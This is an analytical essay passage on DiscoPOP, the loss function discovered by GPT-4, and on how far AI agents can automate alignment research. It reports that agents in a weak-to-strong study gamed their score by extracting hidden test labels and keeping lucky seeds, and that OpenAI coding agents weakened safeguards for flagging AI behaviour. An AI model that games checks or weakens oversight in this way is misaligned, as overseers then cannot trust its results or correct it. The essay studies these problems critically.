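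However, the official DPO model scores 14.73% on the same measure, almost the same as DiscoPOP. AlpacaEval's standard errors reflect the limited number of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, and the difference between the two DPO models suggests that this variation can be as large as DiscoPOP's improvement.

The same problem affects DiscoPOP's strongest result, a comparison with the SFT model that all the training runs started from. After length correction, DiscoPOP won 65.18% of these comparisons, the highest rate of any loss, and DPO won 63.34%. That gap is large relative to the standard errors of about 0.3, but it is smaller than the gap between this DPO model and the official one, which won only 59.88%. Several training runs per loss would have shown how much of this is noise, and they would have taken little compute compared with the search.

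### Summarization and movie reviews

For the summarization task, Lu and colleagues trained the same SFT model on about 8,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries and tested it on 694 posts. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO on three of the four measures. Against human-preferred summaries, DiscoPOP won 87.63% of the time and DPO 88.27%, and DPO also led after length correction. Against the SFT model, DiscoPOP won 53.46% of the time and DPO 54.38%, but DiscoPOP led after length correction, 55.10% to 54.64%. The gaps are all small, and most of the other discovered losses did noticeably worse.

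The movie-review task is more informative in one way, because Lu and colleagues varied β. They took GPT-2, a small and much older model, after supervised fine-tuning on IMDb reviews, and trained it to continue the first few words of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the reward instead of a language-model judge. They plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference model, because a good loss should get a high reward without moving the model far.

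At β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP got more reward than DPO while diverging less from the reference model. At 0.5 and 1.0, both losses got less reward and diverged more, which is odd because a higher β should keep the policy closer to the reference model. DiscoPOP generally still got more reward than DPO at these values. It had a slight advantage over SLiC and the best of the other discovered losses at 0.05 and 0.1. This experiment is the best evidence that DiscoPOP can improve the trade-off between reward and divergence, but it used one easy task and one small model, and its results are averaged over ten rounds of generated text, not over repeated training runs.

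DiscoPOP failed at both ends of the β range. At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, and then training broke down and produced invalid numbers.

The bump would explain both failures. With the τ repair, it stretches from ρ = −0.119/β to ρ = 0.072/β. At β = 0.01 it runs from about −12 to 7, so a pair's ρ has to rise much further to get past it. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the dip on the left. At β = 2.5 the bump is less than a tenth of a unit wide, but the slope at the start is about +2, or 50 times the slope at β = 0.05. Lu and colleagues suggest that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, might prevent the collapse.

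DiscoPOP's sensitivity to β matters in ordinary use. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) argues that many practitioners can't practically search a grid of settings for the best method, so it compares preference losses by how well they perform when the settings change. GPT-4 found the DiscoPOP loss at one value of β, and the width and steepness of the loss's bump depend on β, so it starts at a disadvantage on that criterion.

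### Picking the winner after the test

Lu and colleagues describe DiscoPOP's performance as state-of-the-art and say that it transfers to held-out tasks. They tested all seven losses on those tasks, where PADLL and DiscoPOP did consistently well, and then chose DiscoPOP for its "unconventional properties and performance". This makes the claim weaker than if they had picked DiscoPOP from the search results and then tested it on the held-out tasks.

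The scores on these tasks were never fed back to GPT-4, so the tasks were held out from the search. But the scores were used to choose the DiscoPOP loss from seven candidates. This biases its scores upward, because a candidate can do well partly by luck. A fair estimate would need another task, chosen in advance and not used in the selection.

The results for all seven losses better show what the search achieved. All seven beat DPO on MT-Bench, which was a condition of making the list. Three beat it on AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate, and only PADLL beat it on the uncorrected win rate against human-preferred summaries. If Lu and colleagues had committed in advance to choosing the loss with the top MT-Bench score, they would have presented DBAQL, and the held-out results would have been disappointing.

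PADLL has about as good a claim to being state-of-the-art as DiscoPOP. It scored higher on MT-Bench and on both AlpacaEval measures against GPT-4, and beat DPO on three of the four summarization measures. It is also simpler, since it is DPO with half weight on misranked pairs. DiscoPOP did better in the length-corrected comparison with the SFT model and slightly better on movie reviews. Lu and colleagues describe the differences between the top losses on AlpacaEval as mostly not significant. Calling DiscoPOP "state-of-the-art" is therefore too strong, though it was competitive with DPO at this scale and perhaps a little better at dialogue.

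### What happened after 2024

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library for training language models, offers DiscoPOP as one of more than a dozen loss types. Users can select it by setting one option to "discopop". The default is still DPO's logistic loss.

The library's defaults differ from the paper's. It sets τ to 0.05 but β to 0.1, which makes the bump half as wide and twice as steep as in the search. A β of 0.1 worked on the movie reviews, but Lu and colleagues did not use it for dialogue or summarization. The trainer also clips gradients by default, which they proposed as a remedy for high β. The claim, repeated in its documentation, that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three held-out tasks is wrong for summarization.

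DiscoPOP's availability doesn't show that it works well, and there seems to be no published independent test of it against a well-tuned DPO. Alfano and colleagues ran an experiment with the same base model and preference dataset, which was the most natural place for such a test. They discuss DiscoPOP as related work, but compared their own loss only with DPO, CPO and two other human-designed losses.

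Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of eight losses, but DiscoPOP was not among them either. Their results still help show what to expect from it. Two of the eight, DPO and IPO, have the form f(βρ), so comparing them tests how much the choice of f matters after tuning. On Reddit summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO 91.4%. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO.

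Those differences are tiny for two quite different curves. DiscoPOP is closer to DPO than IPO is over most of its range, so its shape is unlikely to make a large difference after the same tuning, unless the bump does something that no smooth loss can.

The larger gap was between losses that compare the two completions and losses that score each one separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the four that compare completions scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, and the four that score them separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 possible sets of four losses, the first group has the largest lead over the remaining four.

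Gorbatovski and colleagues think that losses that score completions separately waste some of the model's capacity, because they keep adjusting the overall level of the scores for a prompt even when the ranking is already right. A loss that depends only on ρ ignores any change that raises both scores equally, which leaves more capacity for the pairs that the model still gets wrong. If so, the gap should shrink when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. Their results fit that pattern, with seven of the eight losses scoring between 90.2% and 92.6% on summarization. GPT-4's search started from DPO and produced losses that mostly kept DPO's comparison of the two completions, so it largely varied the part of the algorithm that seems to matter less.

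## What does DiscoPOP show about automating alignment research?

Lu and colleagues describe finding new algorithms "without (expert) human intervention" in their abstract. The wording in their introduction, "without continual expert human intervention", is more accurate. GPT-4 worked alone inside the search loop, but experts built the loop and decided what to do with its output.

| Step | Who did it |
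|---|---|
| Choose the problem | People |
| Fix the form of a candidate: four log-probabilities in, a loss out | People |
| Choose the model, preference data and training settings | People, mostly by copying the Zephyr recipe |
| Choose MT-Bench as the score | People |
| Propose, name and code each loss | GPT-4 |
| Train the model and grade its answers | A script, with GPT-4 as the judge |
| Decide what to try next | GPT-4 |
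| Choose the held-out tasks and pick DiscoPOP from seven losses | People |
| Notice the misuse of β and add τ | People |
| Work out why the loss might help | People |

The choice of problem did a lot of the work, because a new preference loss takes only a few lines of code.

GPT-4 still made a real contribution. It wrote the DiscoPOP loss, including a mistake that put the bump in its curve and that a careful person would probably have corrected. GPT-4 was worse at deciding what to try next, since it misread several of the scores.

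### From LLM² to The AI Scientist

When Sakana AI announced DiscoPOP, it presented the project as a step toward a larger goal it called LLM² ("LLM-squared"), in which language models invent better ways to train language models. The company envisioned a model that repeatedly proposes changes to its own training or inference code, with the improvements feeding back into the model that makes the next proposal.

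DiscoPOP supports the first part of this argument, that training algorithms are code and a language model can write usable ones. Sakana AI also tried using Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 to propose losses, and found that both could generally produce suitable ones.

But GPT-4 designed a loss for a separate 7-billion-parameter model and was not itself changed, so no model improved itself. Nobody tested whether training with DiscoPOP makes a model better at proposing losses, and a possible two-point gain in chat win rate gives little reason to expect that it does.

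Later work by Chris Lu, Robert Lange and Jakob Foerster, who all worked on DiscoPOP, is a better case for optimism. Two months after DiscoPOP, they and others released *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system that uses a language model for the whole research process. *Nature* published the work in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a pipeline that comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyzes the data and writes the paper. Sakana AI says that an improved version produced the first fully AI-generated paper to pass human peer review. That paper was one of three submitted to a workshop, and none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

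So in under two years, the model took over several of the tasks in the table above from people. That is fast progress in automating machine learning research. Whether it is also progress in automating *alignment* research depends on what the automated system is designed to improve.

### What the search optimized

The main objection to calling DiscoPOP automated alignment research goes like this:

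1. A search of this kind improves whatever it scores.
2. Here the score was GPT-4's opinion of chat answers.
3. The paper tested neither honesty nor safety.
4. So the search automated the tuning of a preference-training method, not the judgment of whether a model is aligned.

The opening premise is, if anything, generous, because the scores were too noisy for the search to reliably improve even what it measured.

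The premise about GPT-4's opinion is mostly correct. The score partly reflects accuracy, since some MT-Bench questions, such as those on math and coding, have right answers. But the questions are harmless, so a model could do well on them and still deceive users or help with a dangerous request.

The held-out tasks don't fill this gap. They cover chat, summaries and positive movie reviews. The reviews show the problem most clearly, because the task rewards praise no matter how bad the film is. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the same loss would train the model to write negative reviews. The values come from the data rather than the preference loss, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their pipeline to train a model to produce harmful text.

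The conclusion therefore holds, but it applies equally to a lot of human work. Lu and colleagues drew their held-out tasks from the kinds of tests that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. If inventing DPO was alignment research, then so is searching for a better version of it, and GPT-4 did part of that search. Nobody automated the decision about whether the resulting model is safe to use.

### Giving agents a better score

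A defender of automation can answer that this only shows MT-Bench measures alignment poorly. Researchers can build measurable proxies for many alignment problems, and agents can then work on those proxies.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. The teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student a 4-billion-parameter one, and their main task was to pick the better of two chat answers.

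The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if trained on true labels. If the student reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the data where the teacher was most confident, then on all of it at a lower learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68.

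The agents had much more freedom than GPT-4 had in 2024. They could run small experiments before large ones, read training logs and share findings on a forum. In early tests, they performed worse when given a fixed workflow. GPT-4 saw only a score for each trained model, which is probably why a bug led it to avoid label smoothing.

People still chose the problem, the data and the metric, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although their PGR was still almost triple the human PGR.

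They also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without using the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

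Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set worked more like a practice set, and 0.97 is probably too high. Results on new data are a fairer test. After some retuning, the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math and made coding worse.

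The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and found no improvement beyond noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. They tried it only once and suspect that they applied it badly.

This is good evidence for the reply. Given a measurable proxy, agents made faster progress than two people did, on a problem much closer to alignment than chat quality is. But the researchers could compute PGR only because they had the true labels and hid them. People supervising a system smarter than they are would not have true labels. Anthropic says this problem is "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat. It expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them.

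### Why test on different data?

Wen and colleagues' agents tended to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with. FLAIR's DiscoGen, introduced in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), generates tasks designed to expose this. In each task, an agent has to write part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss or the optimizer, and experiments on discovery datasets. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished, using datasets the agent has not seen.

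Many older benchmarks test an algorithm on the same datasets that the agent used to develop it, which rewards overfitting. The researchers found that such results can be misleading when they had another model tune an agent's prompt. On the datasets used for development, a prompt tuned on five tasks did about as well as one tuned on 30, with Elo ratings (the system used in chess) of 1063 and 1047. On the test datasets, the five-task prompt was rated 978 and the 30-task prompt 1067.

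DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, though 98% of them come from one field, reinforcement learning with several agents. DiscoBench is a small fixed selection for comparing models. Goldie and colleagues used it to test three open-weight models against standard human-designed algorithms:

| | Valid solutions | Elo, discovery datasets | Elo, test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | – | 1129 | 1144 |
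| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |

None of the models beat the standard algorithms overall. On the usual Elo scale, the 146-point gap on the test datasets means the standard algorithm would beat DeepSeek's about 70% of the time. Failed attempts don't explain the gap, because they didn't count against a model in comparisons with the baseline. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting. DeepSeek and Devstral did fall further behind on the test datasets, but GPT-OSS caught up slightly.

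The models' task was harder than GPT-4's because they started from empty files. In a separate comparison on faster tasks, DeepSeek produced valid solutions 92.4% of the time when it started from a working algorithm and 75.4% when it didn't. When it had a working algorithm, it often stayed close to it, much as GPT-4 stayed close to DPO.

### Results from frontier models

Those three were not frontier models, and stronger ones do much better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, including modeling human preferences and aligning models against adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent implements the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the baseline.

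Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as that baseline to reach the same score. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly.

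Three of the other findings bear directly on DiscoPOP:

- **Noise.** The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The DiscoPOP search had the same weakness.
- **Novelty.** Of 540 submissions by models, none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined known parts. DiscoPOP, a blend of two known losses, would probably fall into that category too.
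- **Unclear goals.** On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although the experts had been able to see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

The last result matters most for alignment, where there is often no clear score. The models can still work without one, and Opus 5.0 usually built its own test set from public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. But Opus 5.0 seems to lose much of its advantage when it has no score.

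Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models. They had designed the tasks to prevent it, and they withheld test scores from the model that chose the experiments. An auditor running on Opus 5.5 looked for violations and people confirmed the ones it flagged, so the figures would not include cheating that the auditor missed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the company's own use of coding agents to try to capture the messiness of everyday research, which benchmarks leave out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training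 runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase may not be due only to better agents.

Work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI links this growth to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so it can't be used to measure how far agents have taken over alignment research.

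### Can AI safely do alignment research?

Anthropic's main argument for automating alignment research is that AI models already help build their successors, so alignment research has to speed up as well. Agents can run so many inexpensive tests that quantity may make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising. If agents find weak-to-strong methods that work in many areas, researchers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate problems that have no clear score.

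That last step is the riskiest because if a method looks good but has a subtle flaw, the agents trained with it could pass the flaw on to everything they evaluate. Anthropic worries about a related problem it calls "alien science", in which agents' ideas become too hard for people to verify. It says any use of automated researchers will require evaluations they can't tamper with and human inspection of both their results and their methods.

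OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, drew a more cautious conclusion from the acceleration of AI research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he thinks no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organization was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

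Pachocki's point is a serious problem for the argument from speed, though he was not answering Anthropic directly. Agents speed up capabilities research too, and Anthropic says that alignment research more often involves problems without clear measures of success. If agents work best on problems with a clear score, automation could help capabilities more and leave alignment further behind. This is more a reason to slow capabilities work while alignment catches up than an argument against automating alignment research.

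In 2024, Lu and colleagues suggested that future versions of the search could use the trained models themselves to write the next loss function. They warned that this kind of code-level self-improvement "could potentially result in unintended behaviors", but didn't say which ones. Their own search left little room for such behaviors, because GPT-4 could only write a loss function and people decided how to use it. Today's agents often have much more access. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior.
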